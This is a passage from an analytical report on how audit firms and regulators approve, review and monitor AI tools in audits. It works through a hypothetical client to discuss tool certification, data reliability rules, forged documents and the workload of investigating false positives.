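In the summer of 2024 that plan would have been ahead of normal practice. PCAOB staff had just asked the American members of the global networks, which include all four firms, and several other firms with more than 100 listed clients each how they were using generative AI, which produces text or other content on request. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) reports that they used it mainly for administrative work and research. Auditors drafted memos and presentations with the tools, or searched their firm's own accounting and auditing guidance. Some firms banned generative AI from audit procedures because confidential client data might leak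 and the answers might be unreliable.

The firms told the staff that PCAOB standards weren't holding them back, so this caution was their own choice. They also listed tasks they might automate later, such as summarising legal documents, helping to assess risks, and comparing the figures in the accounts with the amounts the auditors had tested.

Firms were already using an older kind of machine learning in live audits. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) covers the British members of the same four networks, plus BDO and Forvis Mazars. The FRC published it in June 2025, but the firms had answered its questions in the second quarter of 2024. At that time, they were starting to use machine learning to search every accounting entry or every sale for unusual patterns, while their generative tools were chatbots and other productivity aids.

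By the second half of 2025, firms were applying AI more directly to the evidence. The IAASB held eight roundtables during that period with 243 participants, including auditors, regulators, investors and academics. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) lists tools that firms were building and expanding, including some for detecting anomalies, testing transactions in detail, and tying out the accounts (tracing each published figure to its source). A year earlier, the American firms had described something close to a tie-out as a future possibility.

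This change makes a tool's errors more serious. An auditor will probably notice if a chatbot finds the wrong page of the firm's manual, because the auditor reads the page. But if a tool wrongly clears Harwick's sale to the water utility, the team may count that result as evidence and never look at the sale again.

Participants in the roundtables expected agents to come next, first working alongside auditors and eventually running entire audits under human supervision, though this was still a forecast in late 2025.

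It is much harder to say how many audits use these tools. The regulators describe the firms as a group, so their accounts don't show which tasks each firm has automated or how widely it uses each tool. The firms' own counts were also incomplete because, when the FRC asked, they generally tracked only their more widely used tools, mostly to manage software licences.

### Who has to check the output

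All the firms investing in generative AI told the PCAOB's staff in 2024 that people would still have to review what it produced. Some added that their policies on supervision and review had not changed. An auditor who used a tool remained responsible for the result and for documenting it, and a supervisor had to review the work as diligently as if no AI had been involved.

That policy makes clear who is accountable, but gives the supervisor little guidance on what to do differently. When a trainee summarises the utility's contract, the supervisor can ask which pages the trainee read and which parts were confusing. The supervisor may also know that this trainee is careful with dates and weak on legal terms. A language model's summary comes without this information, so reviewing it with equal diligence could mean repeating steps that firms designed to catch human mistakes.

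Two years later, the FRC went further in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) for the central teams that develop AI tools. Under this guidance, a reviewer should be competent to spot the faults that a particular tool tends to produce and should judge whether the output is complete. The reviewer may need to form an independent view first, which for a summary could mean reading the original document.

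Participants in the IAASB's roundtables called a human in the loop "non-negotiable". The FRC defines the term as a person who directs, authorises or reviews a system's actions or outputs while it runs. This definition covers both someone who sets an agent's goal and someone who rereads all 1,200 contracts, so a firm's promise to keep a human in the loop means little unless the firm describes what that person does.

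### What the quality standards require

ISQM 1, the IAASB's standard on how a firm manages quality, is the main international rule on approving tools, and Britain has its own edition. According to the FRC's review, it requires a firm to set objectives for the technology it uses. The firm must obtain or develop suitable tools, implement and maintain them, and use them in a way that supports its audits. It must also identify and respond to risks that could prevent this. A companion standard, ISA 220 (Revised), covers quality on individual audits, including how the partner in charge directs and reviews the work.

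ISQM 1 has no checklist or pass mark for AI tools. Its explanatory material, as quoted in the newsletter Audimatiq, says that a firm "may specifically prohibit" the use of an application until the firm has determined that it works properly and has approved it. A firm can instead adopt policies for teams that use an application without that approval. A firm with neither a ban nor a policy would struggle to show that it had managed the risk.

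QC 1000 is the corresponding standard for the audit of Harwick's American parent, and it also treats technology as a resource the firm has to manage. One approval may have to satisfy both standards, because most of the six firms in the FRC's review ran a single certification process across their global networks.

A tool that the firm has approved may not suit a particular client. *Impact of AI on Auditors*, from the Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, recommends that firms assess and approve every tool centrally, whether they built it or bought it, and then approve it again for specific uses on each audit. At Harwick, the second approval would be the time to check whether the contract reader can handle the subsidiary's older agreements, some of which exist only as poor scans.

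### How six firms approved their tools

The FRC uses "certification" to mean the whole process from the first proposal to maintenance after release. Most of the six firms had well-established processes, though some were less mature and had no documented policy.

A proposal usually started with a formal business case describing what the tool should do and how auditors would use it. The methodology specialists, who write the firm's instructions for performing audits, then checked that the tool fitted those instructions. Only two firms recorded the tool's limitations on the certification form. Others said they put that information in training and guidance where relevant, but an auditor who skips the training may never see it. If developers had tested the contract reader only on sales agreements, for example, Harwick's team would need to know that before using it on a lease.

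All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended, for example by comparing its output with the expected answers or examining its code. They often ran a pilot before full release, and some preferred to run it on lower-risk audits. This limits the harm from a faulty tool, but the pilot may not include the difficult cases found in high-risk audits.

Most firms applied the same process to every tool they certified centrally, whatever its risk. A program that reformats a spreadsheet could go through the same steps as one that decides which sales need investigation. There were also ways around central certification:

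- Some firms exempted tools that only a few audit teams used.
- Some older tools had never gone through the formal process, because they were in use before it existed. The firms said they had tested these at the time, with less formal records.
- Some British firms did no further testing on tools that their global network had certified, although they typically contributed to the global tests.
- Audit teams assessed the routines they wrote for a single client themselves, using a template. In some cases the template's wording made it look optional.

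Custom routines need more attention than they did in 2024. Each one used to take a specialist some time to write, which limited their number. A language model can now write one in minutes, and the person who asked for it may not be able to read the code.

The existing tests also didn't fully cover AI. The firms acknowledged that AI brought risks their processes might miss, such as bias or outputs that nobody could explain, and said they planned to add to those processes. The FRC urged them to do so as soon as possible because auditors were already using AI tools.

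Firms controlled access by restricting what staff could download and removing outdated software from their laptops, but they generally didn't monitor whether teams used only authorised, current versions. Restricting downloads does little to stop staff from using a public chatbot, which needs only a browser. Formal training was typical only for global tools that many teams would use, while more specialised tools came with written guidance or a template.

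After release, most firms recertified a tool only if it changed, and usually relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice the change. Two firms required that person to confirm each year whether anything significant had changed. One required every tool to be recertified at least every three years. That interval suits a stable program, but a language model from an outside supplier can change several times in three years. Only some firms had a written policy for withdrawing a tool.

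### Use without a measure of quality

None of the six firms formally monitored its tools to quantify their effect on audit quality. One reported how often teams used certain tools, compared with a target. A usage target can encourage auditors to try a useful tool, but without a measure of quality it can also encourage them to use one that makes the audit worse.

The contract reader's effect on audits is difficult to measure. Audits that use it may uncover more errors because the firm used it first on audits of its largest clients, whose accounts contain more errors. If they uncover fewer, the accounts may have been better or the tool may have missed something. A firm could learn more by choosing at random which of several similar audits use the tool first.

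Firms also have a simpler source of data. The FRC notes in its 2026 guidance that when a firm releases a tool to a few teams before full certification, those teams often carry out the ordinary procedure in full as well. Suppose that auditors and the contract reader separately search 2,000 contracts for rights of return. The auditors find 50 and the tool finds 52, with 46 on both lists. Of the 56 found in total, the auditors missed six and the tool missed four. If their mistakes are independent, both missed about 6 × 4 ÷ 46, or roughly 0.5, more. That number would be higher if both had trouble with the same bad scans. This comparison would be more informative than counting licences, but it measures only how well the tool performs one task, not whether the auditors who relied on it reached better opinions.

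The six firms told the FRC that they wanted to develop their monitoring. The roundtables a year later suggest that the profession has made some progress. Participants described "tiered certification", which presumably means heavier testing for riskier tools, along with continuing monitoring and procedures for escalating strange behaviour. They also said that adoption varied significantly between firms. The IAASB's summary does not indicate that any firm had begun to measure the effect on audit quality. IFIAR (2026), the international forum of audit regulators, published a report on technology in audits in April, but cautions that it does not comprehensively assess how effective the tools are.

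### What can go wrong, according to the FRC

The FRC's March 2026 guidance gives firms a way to organise how they approve generative and agentic tools. It groups the dangers to an audit under three headings: the output may be deficient, people may misuse a sound output, or the firm's methodology may allow an approach that breaks auditing standards.

A language model's output can be deficient in five ways, which would look like this at Harwick:

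| Fault | Example from the contracts |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The tool reports a right of return that isn't in the contract |
| Omission | It leaves out a right of return that is |
| Distortion | It describes a right to return faulty pumps as a right to return any pump |
| Faulty reasoning | It finds that the customer pays on delivery and concludes that ownership passes on delivery |
| Inconsistency | It treats the same clause differently in two contracts |

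These faults can come from outside the model too. An auditor may give it a vague instruction, or attach last year's memo when the facts have changed. Software that turns scanned pages into text may misread a date. The FRC also lists decisions people make while the system runs as a possible cause. Having an agent pause for approval gives no protection if the auditor approves the next step without understanding it.

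Agents add risks of their own because they carry out many steps. If an agent takes ten steps to test a sale and gets each one right 98% of the time, about 18% of its tests will contain at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent. Some mistakes will be harmless, but a later step can magnify a small one. An agent may also drift from its task during a long job, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once and may repeatedly compress its original instructions until their meaning shifts. A firm that tests each component separately could miss these problems.

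Misuse can happen even when the tool does what the firm built it to do. In the FRC's example, a tool checks whether contracts contain leases and summarises the relevant sections. An auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract and so never looks for other obligations the company may have to record in its accounts.

The third risk is in the instructions the firm gives its auditors. An AI tool may cover every item in a population but provide weaker evidence on each than an auditor would get by examining it. Harwick's audit firm might tell its teams that they can replace a detailed reading of 60 contracts with a model's reading of 1,200. The FRC accepts that it may be impossible to compare the two numerically. It doesn't require the new procedure to be as persuasive as the old one, as long as the firm doesn't overstate what the new procedure shows and the audit as a whole meets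 the standards.

### Four ways to reduce the risk

The FRC sets out four groups of measures to reduce the risk of deficient output: system design and development, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. Firms decide how much of each to use, and more of one can justify less of another. This makes the approach flexible, but a weakness in one can affect the next without being noticed.

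Designers can prevent some faults before anyone tests the tool. They can divide a long task into smaller ones, make the model cite a source for each statement, give it a calculator for arithmetic, and set rules about what an agent may do without permission. A second model can review the first one's work. The FRC thinks even the same model can provide a meaningful review if given different instructions, although a model that misreads a clause once may well misread it again. A different model offers more protection, to the extent that its weaknesses differ.

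In certification, the firm examines the tool's inputs and structure and tests its outputs. The FRC applies certification to a tool in a particular use, so approval to summarise board minutes wouldn't cover reading sales contracts. An audit firm usually can't inspect a supplier's training data for a language model, and may not be able to inspect the logic of other components it has bought. It therefore has to rely more on testing outputs than it would for ordinary software. The FRC suggests testing ordinary cases, unusual ones, a diverse range, and cases aimed at known weaknesses.

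A tool that makes no errors in a test can still make errors in use. By the same arithmetic as for invoice approvals, 59 randomly chosen contracts without an error support an error rate below 5%, so the tool could still get nearly 60 of Harwick's 1,200 contracts wrong. The calculation doesn't hold if Harwick's contracts are unlike those in the test or the testers deliberately chose hard cases. Hard cases help testers find weaknesses, but they don't measure how often a tool fails in normal use.

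Staff education and governance cover who may use a tool, for what, and how. A firm can write and test prompts centrally, or let auditors write their own. Auditors' own prompts can fit the client better, but the firm can't certify them in advance. The FRC lists circumstances in which a firm may want tighter control, such as when small changes in a prompt alter the results or when reviewers can't reliably spot the tool's mistakes. In the second case, the firm should also consider whether to use the tool at all.

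The fourth group is human review. The FRC says that lighter review may be appropriate if a tool consistently produces good results in testing and staff know how to use it. This is sensible, since rechecking reliable output adds little, but it leaves the team at Harwick dependent on tests that it didn't perform and whose records stay at the firm's head office. If the central team tested the tool on the wrong kind of contract, the tool could make the same mistake in hundreds of audits and light review could miss it.

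The FRC also allows a firm to tolerate more faults in a tool if the audit is safer overall. Suppose that 12 of Harwick's 1,200 contracts contain an unusual right of return. An auditor who reads 60 randomly chosen contracts without making a mistake has only about a 46% chance of seeing at least one of the 12. A tool that checks every contract but misses one such clause in ten would find about 11 of them on average. The tool is better here, as long as its misses are scattered. If all 12 contracts came from the same law firm and used wording that the tool fails to recognise, it could miss every one, while the auditor would still have a 46% chance of finding at least one.

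That example supports the FRC's reasoning, but it also shows why an average accuracy score isn't enough for approval. The firm also needs to know whether a tool's mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of cases, and which ones. Monitoring after release is the best way to find out, because real clients supply cases that testers didn't think of. The FRC says that firms may recertify a tool if monitoring reveals a problem, if an update materially changes its performance, or if they want to use it for a materially different purpose. None of this is compulsory, and the binding duty is still the general one in the quality standard.

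### Why the IAASB chose guides over new rules

The IAASB faced the same choice between guidance and rules, but for many more countries. According to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Workstream*, the board began work in June 2025 with the working hypothesis that its existing quality standards, with some added support, could handle the risks of new technology. Roundtable participants largely agreed. They considered ISQM 1 and ISA 220 (Revised) a strong foundation, but wanted help applying them to tools that are opaque, change over time or can give different answers to the same question. In December 2025 the board decided to publish non-binding guidance.

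The IAASB published Guide 1, the first part of its *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*, on 11 November 2026. It defines an AI-enabled tool, describes the tool's life cycle, and explains how responsibility divides between the firm and the team on each audit. It also covers what to consider when assessing the risks to quality. The later guides will build on this one and be more practical. Guide 2 will cover what a firm does before it releases a tool, Guide 3 will cover using and overseeing the tool on an audit, and Guide 4 will cover monitoring it and correcting problems afterwards.

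The board's main argument for guidance is that it can publish it sooner than a standard. It can also revise guidance as the technology changes and adapt it to small firms as well as large ones. The duties in ISQM 1 remain binding, so a regulator doesn't need a new rule to act against a firm that uses an untested tool in its audits.

However, Guide 1 came out seventeen months after the project started. Guide 3, which a team reviewing a model's output needs most, will probably come too late for Harwick's 2026 group audit.

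Participants asked the IAASB for greater consistency and reported that firms' practices varied significantly. Guidance can help firms that want to improve, but it is not binding, so a firm that prefers to do less can ignore it and argue that its own approach meets the standard. The PIOB (2026), which oversees the IAASB, has pressed for clear and enforceable requirements in the separate revision of the evidence standards, and asked the board to consult regulators further about auditors who rely too much on technology. It also lists the growing use of non-binding material, and the oversight of that material, as a separate public interest issue. The case for enforceable requirements is at least as strong for the approval of tools, since one poor decision at head office can affect thousands of audits.

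Firms may also treat guidance as more than optional. In *AI related risks in audit*, the accountancy body ACCA advises firms to consider treating alignment with the FRC's March guidance as "a compliance priority", because the FRC has described the guidance as a foundation for its future work. A cautious firm may therefore follow every suggestion, even those that don't suit its tools, in case an inspector asks about them. With a binding standard, the firm would at least know which steps it could safely omit.

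The expert group helping to write the IAASB's guides has 17 members. Seven come from audit firms, including one each from Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, and four come from regulatory bodies, including the FRC and the PCAOB. The firms know their tools best, but they also have an interest in guidance that their current processes already satisfy.

On balance, advice on how to test a model or write a prompt is better left to guidance, because it could be out of date within a year. That argument doesn't apply to some of the basic steps that the FRC found missing at some or all of the six firms. A firm could keep a record of each tool's limitations, retest it after a material change, and track its errors on live audits, whatever kind of model it uses. A short binding rule on those steps would probably stay relevant, and it would reach the firms least likely to read a guide.

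## Testing the data and documents the tool reads

Head office can test a contract reader thoroughly before releasing it, but it can't test the files that Harwick will supply. The audit team must test those files, because even a tool that works perfectly will give wrong results if the files are false.

Harwick's invented customer passed the match with the dispatch records because an accomplice had entered a record for every sale. If one in 100 sales is fictitious and every sale, real or not, has a dispatch record, a match leaves the chance that a sale is fictitious at one in 100. Matching sales to the bank's own records is more useful. If 95% of genuine sales have a matching payment there and only 5% of fictitious ones do, a match cuts the chance to about one in 1,900. The software does the same work in both comparisons, but only the bank comparison provides evidence that a sale is genuine,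 because a fictitious sale would usually have no matching payment.

Most of the data that auditors analyse comes from the company under audit. When PCAOB staff reviewed the tools that the six global network firms reported in the United States for 2023, all the tools used company data and only about 20% also used third-party data. These figures count tools rather than audits, and they predate most of the firms' language models, but the reason for the pattern hasn't changed. The company has the most complete records, though it also has a reason to alter them. Only Harwick, for example, has a full list of its own invoices. Its bank knows how much money arrived but not which pumps it paid for, and each customer knows only about its own purchases.

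### From the source of a file to its level of detail

The auditor starts by checking where the data comes from. Harwick's dispatch dates might come from a scanner at the warehouse gate, or from a clerk who types them in at the end of the week. The route to the auditor also matters, because an auditor who runs the export personally, or watches someone run it, removes one opportunity to change the file on the way.

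The auditor can then test completeness by comparing the number of invoices and their total with the company's ledger and looking for gaps in the invoice numbers. These checks catch honest mistakes, such as a filter that left out every invoice Harwick had cancelled and reissued. Contracts are harder to test because a folder of documents has no total to check against the ledger. The team can check that every customer in the sales file has a contract in the folder, but this won't reveal a side letter, a separate promise that the customer may return the pumps. A language model can't find a clause in a document that nobody gave it, so the auditor may have to ask the customer.

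To test accuracy, the auditor compares some of the entries with the records they came from. Asking what each field means also helps. If "dispatch date" is the day the warehouse printed the shipping label, every entry may be accurate and still not show when the pumps left.

The auditor also considers whether anyone could have altered an entry that was accurate at first. Finally, the file needs enough detail for its purpose. Monthly shipment totals can't show that one truck left five days after the invoice date. The 2024 amendments added this point about detail to AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor is testing the value of home loans, which depends on the price of the houses that secure them. Local house prices are more relevant than local figures that mix houses with commercial buildings. A sensible team settles the level of detail before it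 asks for the file.

### Outside information that passes through the company

If a bank's list of payments reaches the auditor through Harwick's systems, somebody at Harwick could have changed it, even though the list originates outside Harwick and so looks more trustworthy than anything from Harwick's sales office. PCAOB standards had no specific requirement for such information until the 2024 amendments added paragraph .10A to AS 1105. When the firms wrote to the SEC, they were most worried about this paragraph.

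It applies to information that a company receives from an outside source and gives the auditor in electronic form, such as cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders. The auditor has to evaluate whether the information is reliable by doing two things:

- **Part (a):** understand where the information came from and how the company received, maintained and, where applicable, processed it, including the nature of any modifications.
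- **Part (b):** either test the information to find out whether the company modified it, and evaluate the effect, or test the company's controls over receiving, maintaining and processing it.

Part (b) of the 2023 proposal offered a different choice between testing controls over the company's procedures and testing the procedures themselves. Many commenters couldn't see the difference. They also read the proposal as requiring effective controls at every company, and one pointed out that some smaller companies have no controls that an auditor could test. The final text lets the auditor test the information directly.

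A direct test compares the information the company supplied with the version it originally received, or with a version the auditor obtains from the outside source. For example, the auditor might compare an order in Harwick's system with the order the customer sent. Some differences are harmless, such as the PCAOB's example of a date changed from European to American format. Deleting a record, or altering the customer, amount or quantity, can make the information unreliable. Reformatting a date can also cause errors, because 04/01 means 4 January to a European and 1 April to an American.

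The controls the auditor can test instead include general IT controls, such as limits on who can change data, and automated controls in a particular application, such as a rule that rejects a bank file with the wrong total. The paragraph doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The PCAOB expects more when the auditor uses the information to test an account than when the auditor uses it only to identify risks.

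### The firms' objection and the PCAOB's reply

The PCAOB had issued no guidance on paragraph .10A eleven months after the SEC encouraged it to do so. In a letter of 23 July 2025, the Center for Audit Quality (2025) told the PCAOB that some of its member firms doubted whether they could comply by the effective date. Firms had discussed examples with the PCAOB's staff, but the Center wanted written answers available to all firms and inspectors. It asked the PCAOB to delay paragraph .10A alone by one year, then issue guidance or a narrow amendment.

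The letter also warned that firms might incur large costs for little benefit. It quoted SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, who had said that the standard "could be very expensive". Neither the letter nor Peirce estimated the cost. The SEC had already endorsed testing according to risk, so the firms were presumably still worried that inspectors would read the paragraph more strictly than the SEC did.

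The PCAOB replied eight weeks later with its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). The board kept the wording and the effective date, but said auditors can skip the separate testing in part (b) if they conclude that there is "no more than a remote possibility" that someone has modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable for the audit. In reaching that conclusion, they must consider the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information to the planned test, and what they have learned from other work, including part (a). If they do, the PCAOB won't treat the missing test as a violation in its inspections or enforcement.

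Part (a) still applies in every case, as do the general duties to exercise due care and document the work. An auditor who skips the test therefore needs to record why an alteration was so unlikely. The statement covers only the PCAOB's own inspections and enforcement and does not change the text of the standard.

Staff guidance followed on 1 October. The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) describes a company with many small operating expenses, none of them owed to related parties. Suppliers send PDF invoices, which the company stores unchanged. The risk is low and each invoice matters little, so the auditor needs no separate test. In another example, the auditor compares a company's file of tax rates with the rates on the tax authorities' websites as part of the main test. This comparison shows whether the file is reliable,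 so the auditor doesn't have to test it separately.

The supplier example is reasonable, since a dishonest employee would have to forge many small invoices to make a material difference. But it depends on how the company normally handles invoices, and someone who edits a PDF isn't following that process. The exemption is safest where nobody has much to gain from an alteration. It would not suit Harwick's large December sales, when the sales director has a target to meet.

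### An edited row in a file of customer payments

The same guidance has an example in which the auditor does have to test. The auditor compares all of a company's settled sales with customer payments from an automated bank feed. The company's accounting system converts the feed into its own format, so the auditor either compares a selection of payments with the bank statements or tests the controls over the feed.

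Suppose Harwick exports a similar file of 20,000 payments totalling $390 million. One customer has disputed a $600,000 invoice and paid only $60,000. Someone at Harwick changes the payment to $600,000, and the tool reports that the customer has paid in full. A more careful person might change a name instead of an amount, so that a genuine $600,000 payment from one customer appears to settle an invented sale to another.

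| Check | Would it reveal the changed amount? | Would it reveal the changed name? |
|---|---|---|
| Match the file with the sales invoices | No | No |
| Compare the file with Harwick's ledger | Only if the ledger still has the old amount | Only if the ledger still has the old name |
| Compare the file's total with the bank's | Yes, unless another edit offsets it | No |
| Compare 60 random rows with the bank's records | 0.3% chance | 0.3% chance, if the auditor compares names |
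| Compare every row with the bank's records | Yes | Yes, if the comparison includes names |

Weighting the selection by value helps, but the chance of finding a single deliberate edit is still poor. If the auditor picks 150 dollars from the $390 million, there is about a 23% chance of selecting the $600,000 row. A small selection is much better at finding a conversion fault, such as swapped days and months, because that fault would probably show up in the first few rows.

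The staff's approach therefore suits their own example, in which the auditor has identified no fraud risk. Auditors normally have to presume a fraud risk in revenue, so Harwick's team should aim to compare every row. Software that can match 80,000 invoices can also match 20,000 payments. Mismatched names will create some work, because a parent company may pay its subsidiary's invoice, and the bank record will then show the parent's name.

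Testing controls could also help. If Harwick's system blocks changes to imported payments and the auditor finds that the block worked all year, an edit inside the system is unlikely. But the block does not prevent edits once the file is in a spreadsheet on someone's laptop.

All of these comparisons depend on genuine bank records. If Harwick's employees download the statements and email them to the auditor, the person who edited the payment can edit the statement too. In the staff's example, the auditor has already checked the statements while auditing the company's cash. Getting the records directly from the bank is safer, but only if they really come from the bank. The false balances at the German payments company Wirecard show why that needs checking. Even a genuine payment doesn't prove a genuine sale, because a dishonest director can send the company's own money out and bring it back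 under a customer's name.

### One approach for all information in the international draft

The IAASB's August 2026 draft of ISA 500 is broader, applying the same requirement to all information an auditor intends to use, whether or not it has passed through the company. Its new definition of audit evidence follows an "input-output" model, which AUASB (2026) explains in a board paper on an earlier draft. Information is the input, and it becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it, including evaluating its relevance and reliability. Under that definition, Harwick's payment file isn't evidence when it arrives, and it still isn't evidence after a tool has matched it with the invoices if nobody has checked where it came from.

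The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) summarises how auditors would make that judgement. Under the present standard they "consider" relevance and reliability, but the draft would require them to "evaluate" both. To evaluate reliability, they would look at the source and at five attributes: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. For example, if Harwick's sales director picks ten "typical" contracts for the auditor to read, all ten may be accurate and authentic, but the selection may be biased.

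The auditor decides which of the attributes matter for the purpose of the test. The auditor then tests controls over the information's reliability or performs other procedures, much as under part (b) of the PCAOB's paragraph.

The two approaches classify Harwick's bank feed differently. The PCAOB treats it as external information and asks whether the company has modified it. The IAASB's draft treats outside information that the company has processed into its own system as information the company produced, so the auditor evaluates its accuracy and completeness as necessary. In practice, both approaches lead the auditor to compare the feed with the bank's records.

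The draft leaves more to judgement, and the IAASB decided against adding specific documentation requirements to ISA 500. General documentation rules still apply, but if a team doesn't test whether a contract is authentic, an inspector may be unable to tell whether the team judged the point unimportant or never thought about it. Requiring a short written reason would add little work.

The consultation is still open, and the IAASB's *User Consultation Survey on the Exposure Drafts* asks investors and lenders about relevance and reliability, among other topics. Some criticism of the earlier draft is already public. In March, AUASB staff suggested guidance that the source data for an analytical procedure should be independent of the figures being tested, which is also sound advice for any matching tool.

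The staff also questioned a related change to ISA 330. Auditors must currently do some substantive testing, through tests of details or analytical procedures, on every material type of transaction and balance, however low the risk seems. The draft would remove that rule, and the staff objected that risk assessments can be imperfect and controls can fail. Their objection is stronger when auditors use company data to assess the risk, since a false file could make an account look safe enough to leave untested.

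### Forged and AI-generated documents

Unlike a mishandled file, a forged document has no genuine original for an auditor to trace it back to. Harwick's sales director could ask an image generator for a delivery note dated 30 December, with a signature and a crease across the page, and have a language model write matching emails from the customer. Making such a set consistent used to take skill and time. The audit firm's model might then correctly extract the date from the note and report that it agrees with the invoice.

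Auditing standards have never expected auditors to authenticate everything. Under AS 1105, auditors need not be experts in document authentication, but they must change or add to their procedures if something suggests that a document may not be authentic. This rule works less well against good forgeries, because it depends on the auditor noticing something wrong.

The standard also treats original documents as more reliable than copies. Two commenters told the PCAOB that there may be no original document when a customer's computer sends an order directly to the company's system. The PCAOB kept the wording, which it regards as only one example of what affects reliability. For a computer-to-computer order, the closest equivalent to an original is the customer's own record of what it sent.

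The IAASB has changed its mind about how to word the international rule. The March draft of ISA 500 dropped a sentence saying that auditors needn't consider the authenticity of every document, but a similar statement was back by August, as the AUASB's summary shows. The August proposals would remove the phrase about accepting records and documents as genuine from the guidance in ISA 200, which sets out the overall aims of an audit. The PIOB, which oversees the IAASB, lists the auditor's role in authenticity as an issue in the project.

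The restored statement is realistic, since no team could authenticate every invoice and contract at Harwick, but auditors could read it as permission to skip authentication entirely. Removing the phrase from ISA 200 helps a little, but the decision to authenticate still depends on whether the auditor thinks authenticity matters for a particular test.

A revised international standard on fraud takes effect sooner, for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to The Accountant. Companies with calendar financial years will therefore first come under it in the audits of their 2027 accounts. The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised) Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that auditors must stay alert for signs of fraud throughout the audit, and must not design procedures that favour evidence for or against what managers say. The IAASB also removed wording that it thought could undermine professional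 skepticism, meaning the questioning mind and critical assessment of evidence that auditing standards require.

Software that looks for forged images may help, but it can't establish on its own that evidence is reliable. Suppose a detector catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of genuine documents. Among 10,000 documents, ten of them forged, it would flag nine forgeries and about 200 genuine documents. It also couldn't detect false information in a genuine document, such as a delivery note that the warehouse manager had signed for pumps that never left.

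Harwick's auditor would do better to look for evidence outside the director's control. A second document from Harwick's own files adds little, because someone who can generate a convincing delivery note can also generate a matching packing list. The haulier can say when it collected the pumps, and the customer can say whether it ordered them, as long as the auditor finds their contact details independently and not from the suspect document. These enquiries take time, so the team has to reserve them for large or unusual sales and a few picked at random.

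## Investigating what the tool flags and what it leaves unflagged

Once the data has been checked, Harwick's auditor can run the tool. It produces flagged items, which are transactions or documents that the tool or the auditor's own criterion singles out for further investigation. Many are false positives, meaning that the flagged transaction or document turns out to be correct. A working group of the IAASB (2019) expected this, noting that new tools might cover more of a population but leave auditors with "many more items to investigate".

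### Ten thousand flags for 200 errors

A journal entry records a transaction or an adjustment in a company's ledger. Suppose Harwick's ledger contains 1,000,000 journal entries for the year, of which 200 are wrong. The auditor's tool flags 90% of the wrong entries and 1% of the correct ones.

The tool flags 180 of the wrong entries and 1% of the 999,800 correct ones, which is another 9,998. The auditor therefore has a list of 10,178 entries, of which only 1.8% are wrong. The tool has performed exactly as expected, but Harwick has about 5,000 correct entries for every wrong one, so even a low false positive rate fills most of the list with correct entries.

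At two minutes an entry, one person would need about 339 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to review the list. They would check 240 entries a day, of which about four would be wrong. Two minutes is long enough to open an invoice and compare the amount, but not to telephone a customer. If the reviewer recognises 80% of the wrong entries in that time, they find 144 and clear the other 36. With the 20 that the tool missed, 56 errors stay in the accounts. Although the tool flags 90% of the errors, the tool and the reviewer together catch only 72%.

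A firm comparing tools needs to know both the share of errors each tool catches and the share of correct entries it flags. If this tool flagged 0.1% of correct entries instead of 1%, the list would shrink to about 1,180 entries and the review to 39 hours. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add the 20 missed errors to the list but barely change the workload.

### What the auditor has to find out

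The PCAOB's 2024 amendments added three paragraphs to AS 2301, its standard on how auditors respond to risks. They concern tests of details, in which the auditor checks individual items in an account. Under paragraph .48, the auditor should check each selected item using procedures that suit the purpose of the test. For example, checking the price on every invoice doesn't help if the purpose is to find out whether Harwick's December sales belong to this year.

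The PCAOB originally proposed to explain tests of details by contrasting them with analytical procedures. Several commenters objected that software can combine the two. A tool might predict the amount of every sale, add up its predictions and compare the total with the accounts. The board dropped the contrast but kept the two categories, because it had found no example in its research of an analytical procedure that could deal with a significant risk by itself, and commenters had offered none.

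Paragraph .48 makes it hard to treat an anomaly score as a test of details. A high score shows that an entry is unusual, but the tool hasn't checked whether the entry's date or amount is right, so the test begins when somebody examines the entry.

Under paragraph .49, investigating flagged items is part of the auditor's response to the risk of misstatement, and the auditor should determine whether the items, individually or in aggregate, indicate misstatements or deficiencies in the company's internal controls.

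A reviewer who sees one entry at a time can miss the combined effect of the errors. If each of the 180 wrong entries overstated Harwick's profit by $15,000, the total overstatement would be $2.7 million, well above materiality.

The duty to look for control deficiencies also means that a false positive can be informative. Suppose a manager both entered and approved 300 of the flagged entries. All 300 amounts may be correct, but Harwick's system should have required a second person to approve them. If the auditor tested fewer entries because that control appeared to work, they need to reconsider how many to test. Review software that offers only "error" and "no error" would not record this problem.

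#### Planning or testing

An auditor might try to avoid most of this work by calling the tool's run a risk assessment. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023) explains that an auditor who uses a tool only to identify risks may not have to investigate every unusual item, because such a procedure isn't meant to find individual errors. In its example, a chart shows unexpectedly high sales of some products in certain months. The sales director mentions a new bonus plan, and the auditor reads the plan and compares it with those products and months. The auditor may conclude that fictitious sales are more likely and plan further tests.

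By that point the auditor has a better plan but no evidence that the sales are genuine. Under the amended AS 1105, an auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes should achieve each of its objectives. Harwick's auditor therefore can't justify leaving the 10,178 entries uninvestigated by saying the run was only for planning, and then count the same run as a test of all 1,000,000.

### When flagged items can be investigated together

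The PCAOB pictured a tool returning "dozens or even hundreds of items", far fewer than Harwick's 10,178. Even for these smaller numbers, the board allows auditors to group items that share a characteristic and perform further procedures on the group. In its example, customers' payments differ from their invoices because exchange rates have changed. Grouping these differences may be appropriate if the customers' contracts allow them and the company has accounted for them properly, but grouping unrelated items may not be.

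At Harwick, the tool might flag 900 payments from European customers. The sales office explains that the contracts let these customers pay in euros at the rate on the day of payment. The auditor confirms this in the contracts, then has software use published exchange rates to recalculate all 900 differences. If 870 agree, the auditor can check Harwick's accounting for those as a group and investigate the other 30 one by one. In one of the 30, the customer may have held back 4% of the price because some pumps were faulty, and a clerk may have recorded the shortfall as an exchange loss.

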